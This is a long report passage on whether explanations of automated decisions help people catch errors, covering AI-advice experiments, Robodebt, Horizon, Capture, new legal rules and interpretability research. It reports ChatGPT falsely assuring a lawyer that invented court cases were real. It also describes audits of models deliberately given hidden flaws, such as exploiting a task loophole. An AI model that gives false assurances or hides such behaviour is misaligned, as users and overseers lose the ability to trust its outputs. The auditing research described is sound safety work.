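Earlier studies seemed to show that explanations help, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the participants. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made participants agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if they understood nothing.

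Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the average participant. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the answer.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights explaining the answer reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the tasks, but they did make people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions but helped them catch more errors on the book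 reviews, possibly because most of the AI's errors there were obvious to a human reader.

The researchers also analysed what participants wrote about their methods. Only 17 people, about 5% of those who had seen explanations, described using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 said they used the highlights to read faster.

People can get worse at catching errors while their overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official reviews 100 automated decisions, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, she accepts 68 of the 80 right decisions and catches 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she judges 78 cases correctly. With explanations, she accepts 72 of the right decisions but catches only six of the wrong ones. She still judges 78 cases correctly, but she has approved wrong decisions about four more people.

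The largest recent summary of the evidence is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of 27 articles, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people without any help by about half a standard deviation. Compared with people who received the advice alone, in studies with 7,706 participants, the gain was 0.09 standard deviations, which is less than one percentage point if individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the least risk of bias, and 0.28 in the most questionable ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

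Newer experiments have tested explanations written in ordinary language. One of them, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), found that participants relied on the AI more when they had an explanation written by a large language model, but much of the increase came on questions where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy did not change. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating, but it matches what Bansal and colleagues found with highlights.

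An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after reading its explanation, while their confidence rose. The sample was small, roughly 27 people judging by the test statistics. Participants also ignored a lot of good advice, even though the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

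Responsibility may be part of the reason. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak and colleagues (2026) had 200 people put items into price categories with an AI's help. Explanations had a direct benefit, but they also led people to trust the AI's competence more and assign it more of the responsibility. Both changes encouraged overreliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong.

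Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust but may also lead them to accept incorrect recommendations. In August 2026 *Nature Medicine* published an experiment in which primary care physicians and lay people looked at images of skin, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reported that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations.

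In some experiments, explanations improved people's decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the odds of a correct decision were about 16% higher when the advice came with a written explanation, and there was no measurable fall in how often people overrode wrong advice. The gain was 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, and the confidence interval for the odds only just excluded no effect. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* describes a larger benefit for people without medical training who were interpreting radiology reports, whose group decisions matched the experts' answers more often when they had an explanation.

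Explanations don't always mislead people, but an agency that adds them to its caseworkers' screens has no good reason to expect the caseworkers to catch more errors. It should measure how many they catch.

### Making it cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, thought that earlier experiments had mostly used explanations that took as much work to check as the original problem took to solve. For example, reading a paragraph about a logic question takes about as much effort as answering the question. They predicted that people would catch more errors if the explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone.

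They tested this with mazes, because everyone can follow a maze and its size controls the difficulty. Participants chose which of four exits was correct, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For half of the 340 participants in the main comparison, the screen also highlighted the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it would see the mistake.

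The highlighted route made no difference on small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, or on medium ones of 25 by 25. On large mazes, 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but following a line and looking for a wall is quick. Three variations showed how much the effort mattered:

- The researchers described the same route in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it. Participants then accepted wrong answers about as often as those with no explanation.
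- They coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.
- They raised the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents, and overreliance fell.

The group with the blue route was very small, and the researchers had to know where the AI had gone wrong to colour the route. Outside a laboratory, anyone who knew that could correct the answer. Mazes are also unusual because a valid route to an exit proves that the exit is right, whereas highlighted words in a review show only what influenced the model.

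*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports this distinction. It reanalysed earlier experiments to estimate how much the explanations could have told people that they did not already know. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions when the task was to detect deceptive text. When the task was to judge the sentiment of reviews, none of the explanations contained much useful information that people lacked, so people had little to gain from them.

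A simple version of the cost-benefit argument makes the hypothesis easier to apply. Suppose that a person checks an output when

p × d × B > c

where p is the chance they think there is of an error, d is the chance that checking would reveal it, B is what they gain by catching it and c is the cost of checking. An explanation can lower c, as the highlighted route did. It can raise d by showing people what to look for. But a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can also lower p, and then people check less. This would account for both sets of results, since the route through the maze cut the cost of checking while the persuasive paragraphs mostly made an error seem less likely.

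The average Robodebt debt was about A$2,200. Suppose a recipient must disprove her debt and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is wrong. If she has her payslips, she has a 90% chance of proving an error, so checking is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × A$2,200 = A$990, which justifies an afternoon's work. If she has thrown them out and her employer has closed, her chance of proving an error might be 5%, and checking is worth A$55. If somebody explains averaging to her and she becomes 90% sure that the debt is wrong, checking is worth A$1,782 with payslips but only A$99 without them. The probabilities are invented, but they show why the same explanation can be useful to one recipient and almost useless to another.

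### Fabricated citations and how people found them

Language models are much harder to explain than Robodebt or Horizon, but people have often quickly caught them citing court cases or books that don't exist. An invented reference can have a plausible title, author and date, but anyone can look it up without knowing why the model invented it.

In 2023, lawyers suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT. About two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they had searched for the decisions and could not find them. One of the lawyers who relied on the brief had checked one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT falsely assured the lawyer that the case existed and was in the main legal databases, where a search would have shown that it wasn't. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

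The Australian government had a similar experience in 2025 with a report on the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. It paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for the report. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to publications that did not exist, including a book credited to a colleague whose work he knew. The report also included an invented quotation from the judgment in Deanna Amato's case, which had ended Robodebt. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

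Both errors were discovered within weeks or months. Published judgments and library catalogues exist independently of the model, outsiders can consult them, and everyone involved accepts them, which was never true of a postmaster's own figures. When the airline's lawyers could not find a decision, no one blamed the law reports.

These cases are a biased sample, because they leave out invented citations that nobody looked up. They also show that making citations easy to check is not enough. The lawyers who filed the brief and Deloitte could each have checked theirs in a few minutes. The people who caught the errors had a reason to be suspicious, since the airline's lawyers wanted to win and Rudge knew the field. In the maze experiment, a larger bonus had a similar effect.

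Looking up a reference also catches only the crudest error, a source that does not exist. In a claim against Qatar National Bank that reached the High Court in London in 2025, 18 of the 45 cases cited for the claimant did not exist. Many of the others were real but did not contain the quoted words or support the argument. Finding that out means reading each judgment, which can take hours. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes a "source barrier" when a chatbot gives no references, because the user cannot easily verify the answer and has to trust it, and warns that a chatbot may also misrepresent the references it does give. A list of real sources can therefore make an answer look verified when nobody has checked it against them.

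### Payslips and ledgers

The table applies the hypothesis to outputs from several systems. The third column matters most, because a record is little use to someone who cannot access it.

| Output | Independent record | Who could get it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation of an invented case | Law reports | Anyone with access to a legal database | The other side's lawyers noticed |
| Robodebt debt | Payslips and employers' payroll records | Recipients who had kept them, or the department by asking employers | Very few debts reached external review |
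| Horizon shortfall | Proof of what had really entered and left the branch | Usually nobody, since branches kept their accounts on Horizon | Most postmasters could not disprove the figure |
| EVAAS score | None for the quality of teaching | Nobody | Teachers won without proving any score wrong |
| COMPAS score | None for a crime that has not happened | Nobody | Loomis lost |

Robodebt fits the hypothesis well, since challenging a debt depended heavily on whether the recipient still had payslips. The department could usually have checked more easily by contacting the employer, as Centrelink did once Amato sued. The scheme saved the department money by passing that work to people who were much less able to do it.

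An accurate record could also fail to reveal the error. Recipients who looked at their annual tax summaries would find the same total as the department's, because both came from the employer. The match confirmed their income for the year but not for any particular fortnight, and it might even have reassured people who were about to accept a false debt.

Postmasters could compare Horizon's figure with the cash in their safe. They could see that the two disagreed, but not which was right, and the Post Office assumed that the cash was missing. To settle the question, a postmaster needed evidence, independent of Horizon, of how much cash should have been there. The postmaster at Dalmellington had it because she ran both branches. Lee Castleton's signed accounts could not reveal Horizon's errors because their figures came from Horizon.

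An explanation could have made checking easier for some postmasters, as the highlighted route did for people in the maze. A warning about duplicated deliveries would have helped them far more than an account of how terminals exchange messages, although the account would have explained the fault better.

### Where cheap checking isn't enough

Some institutions do the check and ignore the result. Human Services compared averaged debts with manual calculations in 2014, so its remaining cost of checking in the formula above was almost zero. But acting on the result would have lost the government the savings it was counting on. For an institution in that position, B is negative, and making checks easier will not change what it does.

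Predictions are different because, as Loomis found, there is often no record to check them against. Sending a defendant to prison also removes most of the chance to find out whether he would have reoffended. An explanation is therefore more useful to him than it was to the recipient with payslips, because he has no easier check to use. It might show, for example, that the tool treats an arrest without a conviction as evidence of danger, and he could ask a judge whether that is fair.

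We can learn little about such cases from these experiments. Researchers usually need to know the right answer to count mistakes, which is why participants solved mazes and judged reviews. When there is no right answer, an explanation has to help people argue about whether a reason is good, and none of the experiments measured that.

Nor did any of them measure whether explanations make people more willing to appeal. The participants were in the position of officials who receive advice and decide other people's cases. A person who has lost a benefit has much more at stake than a 50-cent bonus, knows things about their own life that are not in the system's data, and considers one decision instead of a hundred. These differences should make them better at using an explanation. But a convincing explanation might persuade people with good cases to give up, just as it persuaded participants to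 accept wrong answers. Those who did appeal would still have to convince a reviewer, who might believe the same explanation.

The evidence is more directly relevant to institutions that defend an automated system by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, as UnitedHealth did when it promised that physicians would decide. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, their business school, combinations did well on tasks where people were already better than the AI. A physician reviewing a refusal of care may catch the program's errors if she knows the patient. If she has only the program's answer and its reasons, she is in much the same position as the people who were pricing apartments.

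## Would the rules adopted since these scandals catch the next flawed system?

Reviewers who have only a program's answer and its reasons need something to check them against. Since 2023, lawmakers and judges in Australia, England and Wales, the United States and the European Union have reconsidered how much to guarantee people who face automated decisions. They have made the most progress in telling people that software was involved and, in Europe, why it reached its decision. They have done less to help people get evidence that an output is wrong, which most postmasters could not get.

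Carney tested the Australian reforms by imagining a new scheme with Robodebt's weaknesses and following a complaint through the system. He concludes that one person with a wrong debt now has an adequate way to get it corrected, but that the reforms are still weak against a fault that affects thousands of people at once.

### Finding out that software was involved

From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act requires an organisation to disclose in its privacy policy when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one. The organisation does not have to explain how the program works. Had this rule applied during Robodebt, someone who received a debt letter could have learned from the department's privacy policy that a computer was involved, but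 not that it used averaging.

Australian government departments must also publish statements about their use of AI. Carney cites a February 2026 evaluation that found patchy compliance, and there is no single place to look the statements up. He is more hopeful about a change to disability insurance law, which the government says will require decision notices to state when a computer program made the decision. People would then have this information when deciding whether to object.

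The government rejected the Royal Commission's recommendation to end the automatic exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. Carney warns that a future scheme's method could be hidden in such documents. For Robodebt, the exemption may have mattered less than it appears, because the submission that went to Cabinet's budget committee did not mention averaging. The revealing papers were earlier drafts and legal advice, and agencies can usually withhold legal advice on other grounds.

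### Learning why

European Union law gives people the clearest right to an explanation. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted this phrase in February 2025 (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer a poor risk.

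The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to show how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see. Eric Loomis had no such right, and the Wisconsin justices upheld his sentence without seeing how COMPAS weighed his answers.

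The court's suggestion would work badly for a scheme like Robodebt. Take the casual worker who earned $13,000 in half a year and claimed benefit for the other half. An official could truthfully tell her that she would have owed nothing if her yearly income had been $2,704 or less, because that averages $104 a fortnight, an amount the income test in that example ignores. She would learn how far she was over the limit, but not that the department had assumed she worked all year. If the official instead told her the principle, that the department spread her yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights, she could spot the mistake at once.

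The data-protection right covers only decisions that software makes alone. In 2023 the same court extended it to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily, but an institution can still argue that one of its staff made the real decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of those cases. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision if it was based on output from a high-risk AI system and significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits.

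The duties on developers and users of such systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk were postponed too, so people probably cannot use the right until December 2027.

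The EU's AI Act would not have helped the people in this report's two main cases. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which describes both Robodebt's averaging and Horizon's bookkeeping. Someone in Europe who received a letter like Robodebt's could ask for an explanation under data-protection law but not under the AI Act.

### Getting evidence that the output is wrong

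In England and Wales, the presumption of computer reliability meant that a postmaster had to find some reason to doubt Horizon before the prosecution had to prove that it worked. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the rule. In early 2026 the House of Lords debated amendments on the rule to the Victims and Courts Bill, which has since become law.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes procedural rules for the criminal courts, then approved modest draft rules on computer evidence on 1 May 2026, according to its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). Before going further, ministers were to consult the peers who had taken part in the debate.

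The committee framed the draft as a way to promote compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 concerns business records that pass on information somebody supplied. Section 129 applies when a machine's statement depends on information from a person, and requires proof that the information was accurate. Neither section requires proof that the software handled the information correctly. Proof that the Dalmellington postmaster had entered the right amount would not have revealed that Horizon then recorded it three more times. Section 129 also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set or calibrated.

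Rules of procedure may also be the wrong way to change the presumption. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) records its agreement that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that remained a matter for the common law, which judges make through their rulings. The presumption also comes from the common law, so abolishing it would probably take an Act of Parliament or a ruling by a senior court. The June minutes do not mention the draft on computer evidence.

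#### The cost of proving every computer sound

At the May meeting, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. This is a serious objection, because a routine trial can involve phone records, bank statements, a breath test and the time stamp on a security video, each from a different machine. If prosecutors needed an expert for each one, defendants could delay trials by disputing computers that nobody had reason to doubt.

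Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500,000 cases a year include computer output and that proving the computer worked costs £300 each time, or £150 million in total. If a fault matters in 500 of those cases and the checks find all of them, each discovery costs £300,000. The checks would probably find far fewer, because most witnesses would sign a standard form, as Fujitsu's witnesses more or less did.

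Suppose instead that prosecutors had to hand over the system's fault records only when its output was central to the case and the defendant disputed it. Doing this in 5,000 cases, at £3,000 each, would cost £15 million. If half of the faults that matter were in those cases, and the records revealed them, each fault found would cost £60,000.

A duty limited to disputed cases would have covered Seema Misra on the theft charge, because she blamed Horizon and her expert asked for the logs. It would not have helped postmasters who saw no way to prove the software wrong and so pleaded guilty. To protect them, prosecutors would need to disclose known faults before asking for a plea, which would cost more but still much less than certifying every breath test.

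#### Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the expert's methods are reliable. A party could avoid this by having a technician who knows nothing about a program run it and present its output. Federal judges have been working on proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same standards to that output as to an expert's opinion.

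The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules released a first draft of a rule on AI evidence for comment in August 2025. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair (Furman, 2026), describes the response as mixed but helpful. A few people thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, such as the ACLU, replied that courts were already admitting AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. Some wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought unbiased tests of a system's accuracy could be enough.

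On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead with the proposed rule for now. It rewrote the rule and planned to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting, partly to find out whether a rule was necessary. The new version would need another round of public comment, so on the usual timetable it could not take effect before late 2029.

The rewritten rule would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances, and the other side would have to receive reasonable notice. Under the draft commentary, judges would also consider whether the opponent has access to the system and enough information about how and why it works. Misra's expert had asked for much the same thing. The committee includes Valerie Caproni, the judge who ordered New York's crime laboratory to disclose its DNA program.

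According to the commentary, a court should usually find that a party offering evidence from a system nobody can explain has not shown that the method is reliable. The party could still succeed if an expert described how the system learned and proved, for example through validation studies, that it had a low error rate. The committee would therefore accept either an explanation or testing as a way of showing reliability.

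The committee narrowed the rule by replacing the term "machine-generated" evidence with "artificial intelligence", because most commenters had complained that the original was too broad. It defined artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Horizon recorded and added up transactions, so a court might well decide that the rule didn't cover it. The rule would not have helped Loomis either, because a state court sentenced him, and these rules generally don't apply to sentencing even in federal courts.

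### Reaching someone who can reverse it

Australia replaced its Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024 with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which Carney regards as much harder for the government to game. The new tribunal can publish anonymised reasons for important rulings even when the hearing was private. Its president can send a significant case to a panel of senior members, and other members must consider the panel's ruling when they decide similar cases.

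Recipients still can't ask for a review until there is a formal decision. The department running Robodebt often refused to make one or delayed doing so, which left people arguing with the officials who had sent the letter. The High Court ruled in 1990 that a decision generally means the final outcome of a process. The government has acknowledged that it needs to revisit this definition but has not yet settled on a new one.

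The definition can leave out tools like the one that sorts Australian jobseekers into employment services. That tool determines how much help people get and what they must do to keep their payments. Its method is secret, and people cannot appeal the result because the result does not count as a final decision. In May 2026 the government announced it would replace the tool.

People must also go through an internal review before the tribunal will hear them. The department once made them ask the original official to reconsider first, although no law required this. In 2022 it replaced that step with an explanation from a subject-matter expert. Carney worries that people will think the explanation is compulsory, and that another stage will exhaust some of them before they reach the tribunal. Offering to explain decisions could therefore lead fewer people to challenge them.

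Access to lawyers also remains uncertain. Victoria Legal Aid brought the cases that ended Robodebt, but no law stops a future government from forbidding legal aid bodies to bring such cases, and none guarantees them enough money to do so.

#### Capture

The British response to Horizon left out people the Post Office had prosecuted over its earlier software. In the 1990s, some branches did their accounts on a program called Capture. The forensic firm Kroll later found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had caused shortfalls. Parliament's 2024 Act quashed Horizon convictions in bulk, but former Capture users who were convicted must apply individually to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can refer a conviction to the Court of Appeal.

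Narinder Aujla, who ran a branch in Dudley, is one of them. When Capture showed losses, the Post Office's helpline told him to roll them over to the next week, and the total grew each time. A court convicted him of theft in March 1998 and sentenced him to four months in prison. He later repaid £10,000. His case went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC*.

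In 1997, before Patricia Owen's trial, her solicitors commissioned an expert report that identified several faults in Capture that users would not necessarily notice. The court still convicted her in 1998 of stealing £6,000. She died in 2003, and the Commission did not refer her case until October 2025. Her case shows that an explanation can achieve little in a court that trusts the software, although the law at the time still required the prosecution to show that its computer evidence was reliable.

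The Post Office's chairman, Nigel Railton, agreed in January 2026 that legislation should overturn all Capture convictions. The Post Office still decided to contest all three pre-Horizon appeals then before the court, according to Flinders in *Post Office to contest Capture conviction appeal despite chairman support*. One appellant, Steve Marston, had run his branch with paper accounts since 1973 and reported no problems until Capture arrived. The court refused the Post Office's request for two more months to respond to his appeal, Computer Weekly reported in *Court of Appeal rejects Post Office Capture case delay request*. The chair of the board that advises on compensation for Horizon victims called the decision to contest the appeals "an insult", according to The Justice Gap's *Post Office decision to contest Capture appeals ‘an insult’ to victims*.

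There is a reasonable argument for deciding the cases individually, because quashing every conviction would clear some people whose convictions did not depend on the software. By November 2026 the Criminal Cases Review Commission had received 40 applications about pre-Horizon systems and rejected 21 because it saw no real possibility that the court would overturn the conviction. But it had referred only four and was still reviewing 12, almost three years after a television drama brought Capture to public attention. Many of the applicants are elderly, and Parliament accepted the same risk of clearing guilty people when it quashed the Horizon convictions.

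### Correcting everyone's case

The new Australian tribunal's most important power is to report faults that affect many people. Its president can refer them to ministers, heads of departments and the Administrative Review Council, which oversees the review system. The department concerned must report within three months on what it has done, and the tribunal and the council must publish details of referrals in their annual reports.

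This power would have been useful against Robodebt. Under the present law, the president could have referred Carney's March 2017 ruling against averaging within weeks, and the department would have had to answer the council by mid-2017. One ruling is enough to start this process, so the power could have worked even though only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached external review.

Three months is still a long time for an automated system. At the 20,000 letters a week that Robodebt reached, the department would have sent another 260,000 before its answer was due. The law also requires the department to report on its actions, but not to correct anything.

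Much depends on what the tribunal makes public. Unlike the old tribunal, it does not hold its second round of social security hearings in public. Carney cites figures showing that it had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July 2025. It had finished 4,358 such cases by the end of June, so it published roughly one in 40. That may well be enough if members choose the right decisions to publish.

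#### The apportionment debts

The power had its first real test almost immediately. Income apportionment was an older method for handling payslips that did not line up with benefit fortnights. Officials spread the pay evenly over the days the payslip covered.

Suppose a café worker earns $600 in one week, loses her job and claims benefit from the start of the next. Her payslip covers both weeks, so apportionment assigns $300 to her first fortnight on benefit, although she earned nothing in it. On the illustrative rates used earlier for Robodebt, this cuts her payment by $102.60. Her payslip shows the total but not the days she worked, so she would need a roster or timesheet to disprove the debt.

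The Ombudsman reported on the lawfulness of the practice in August 2023. In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal found that officials had apparently not allocated a recipient's income to the right fortnights, and the department stopped recovering the affected debts. In December 2024, two months after the new tribunal opened, its president referred this as his first systemic issue. The council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry. Carney still thinks the tribunal passed this test "with flying colours", because it identified and referred the problem quickly. He thinks the larger challenge is getting ministers and departments to act promptly on a referral.

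In late 2025 Parliament dealt with the legal problem another way, by passing a law that retrospectively validated the old calculations and created a scheme of small payments for people affected. Such a law can make the debts lawful without making the allocation of the café worker's pay any more accurate. It also removes the kind of legal argument that defeated Robodebt.

#### The cancelled payments

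The Targeted Compliance Framework did much worse. Since 2018 it has monitored whether unemployed people meet the conditions of their payments. It gives them points for failures and places them in a green, orange or red zone, shown on a phone app. Its software could suspend or cancel payments automatically. Deloitte's report with invented references was about this system.

Parliament changed the law, but the department did not update the software to match, so the framework cancelled payments unlawfully from April 2022. The new tribunal neither detected the fault nor referred it. The department paused the cancellations itself after it realised that they did not match the legislation, a step Carney calls very belated.

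The Ombudsman reported on the failure in August 2025. As in Robodebt, the causes included a legal branch with less influence than the policy staff, poor consultation and a failure to seek or record outside advice. In December 2025 the department promised that public servants would always take part in decisions to penalise people. It planned to restart some of the paused penalties from 26 October 2026.

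Anyone could have found the mismatch by comparing the program's rules with the amended Act, without a sophisticated explanation of the framework. But a person whose payment stopped was unlikely to make that comparison. Someone with little money may meet the requirement to get the payment back quickly, and then has less reason to appeal. If few of the people affected appealed, the tribunal had little chance to notice the mismatch.

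### What would still get through

The table gives the position in December 2026, or at the latest recorded step before it.

| Measure | Status | What it gives a challenger | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian privacy duty | Applies from 10 December 2026 | Notice that software is in use | How the software works |
| Ending automatic secrecy for cabinet papers | Refused | Nothing | |
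| Australian tribunal's referral power | In force since October 2024 | A chance that one ruling helps others | A duty to correct the fault |
| English draft rules on computer evidence | Approved in May 2026 for ministers to discuss with peers | Better checks on information that people supply | Faults in the software itself |
| Bulk quashing of convictions | In force for Horizon since 2024 | A quashed conviction without an appeal | Capture and other early systems |
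| US Rule 707 | On hold | A test of reliability before trial | Ordinary accounting software |
| EU data-protection right | In force | An intelligible explanation | Many decisions in which a person has the final say |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Probably usable from December 2027 | An explanation of the AI's role | Simple rule-based software |

The rules in force would probably stop an exact repeat of Robodebt sooner, because a ruling like Carney's would now be harder to bury. They would do much less to stop a repeat of Horizon. The draft rules do not change the presumption, and the records a defendant needs would again belong to the company that wrote the software and the organisation relying on it.

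Australia has not yet adopted the general framework for automated decisions that the Royal Commission recommended in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on it in November 2024, and the government renewed its commitment in July 2026. Carney criticises the consultation paper for neglecting how anyone would monitor or enforce the rules. He wants people on welfare to have a right to see the code. If a supplier refuses, he thinks the government should build its own system even if that costs more. Access to the code would help experts who act for recipients, but few recipients could use it themselves.

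He sees more promise in a proposal by the legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng for a body that would review individual cases and continually monitor whether automated systems work properly, without waiting for someone to appeal. The Ombudsman already had strong powers during Robodebt, but the Royal Commission found that the office left them unused and kept its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. A 2025 law obliges officials to help the Ombudsman and gives the office more access to records, but a monitor would need to run its own tests as well as ask departments for the tests they have run.

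For a system like Robodebt, such tests would take little work. Based on the department's own 2014 comparison, a monitor that checked 20 averaged debts against payslips would have expected to find about 19 wrong.

The same approach would have worked poorly for Horizon. If one branch statement in 10,000 contained a false shortfall, a monitor that checked 1,000 statements would have about a one in ten chance of finding any. Reading the known error log would work better.

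## What could interpretability research add, and for whom?

Fujitsu's engineers could log Horizon's faults because people had written its rules and could look up what each one did. Nobody writes the rules inside a neural network, so making something like an error log for one requires studying it after training, as interpretability researchers do. Many of these researchers work for the companies that built the models, so the developer learns of a fault first, as Fujitsu did.

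### Features and circuits

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for this research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Early researchers found single neurons in image-recognition models that responded to a car or a wheel, but most neurons in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

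Researchers now untangle some of this with sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing used to find combinations of neurons that correspond to one concept, called a feature. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a model called Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be 3% of them. Anthropic also strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

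Circuits are groups of features that work in sequence. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin. A similar trace might expose an error like Robodebt's in a learned model. If the trace showed the model converting yearly pay to fortnightly pay without using the dates of work, an engineer would know what had gone wrong. By 2025 researchers had found only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

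Anthropic tried interpretability tools in an audit. One team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and Amodei reports that some of them used the tools productively. He does not compare them with teams that lacked the tools. The teams also knew there was a flaw to find, whereas the Post Office treated Horizon's data as accurate.

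*AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools and tried to name its behaviour. It did best with tools that only let it question the model and examine the answers. Some other tools found relevant evidence but didn't help, because the agent used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. People given explanations in the experiments on AI advice had similar trouble. The strong results from questioning alone are fairly good news for outsiders, who are more likely to get permission to question a model than to inspect its workings.

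### Words that a model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a method for reading concepts that a model is using but has not put into its answer. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. After the last layer, it converts these numbers into scores for what to write next.

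The Anthropic team measured how a small change in a middle layer's numbers, h, would alter the final layer's numbers, both at that point in the text and later on. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts to get a table, J:

J = average of (change in final numbers ÷ change in h)

They could then skip the remaining layers and convert the middle layer directly into word scores, using the model's own conversion table, W:

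scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The "norm" step rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions, so neither changes which word comes first. As a toy example, suppose h is just two numbers, 2 and 1. On average, each unit of the first adds 3 to the score for "spider" and 1 to the score for "web", while each unit of the second adds nothing to "spider" and 2 to "web". "Spider" then scores 6 and "web" scores 4, so "spider" comes first. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

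The researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which never mentions a spider. The lens showed "spider" partway through the processing. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. This shows that the pattern helped to cause the answer, because replacing a pattern that merely accompanied the answer would have made no difference.

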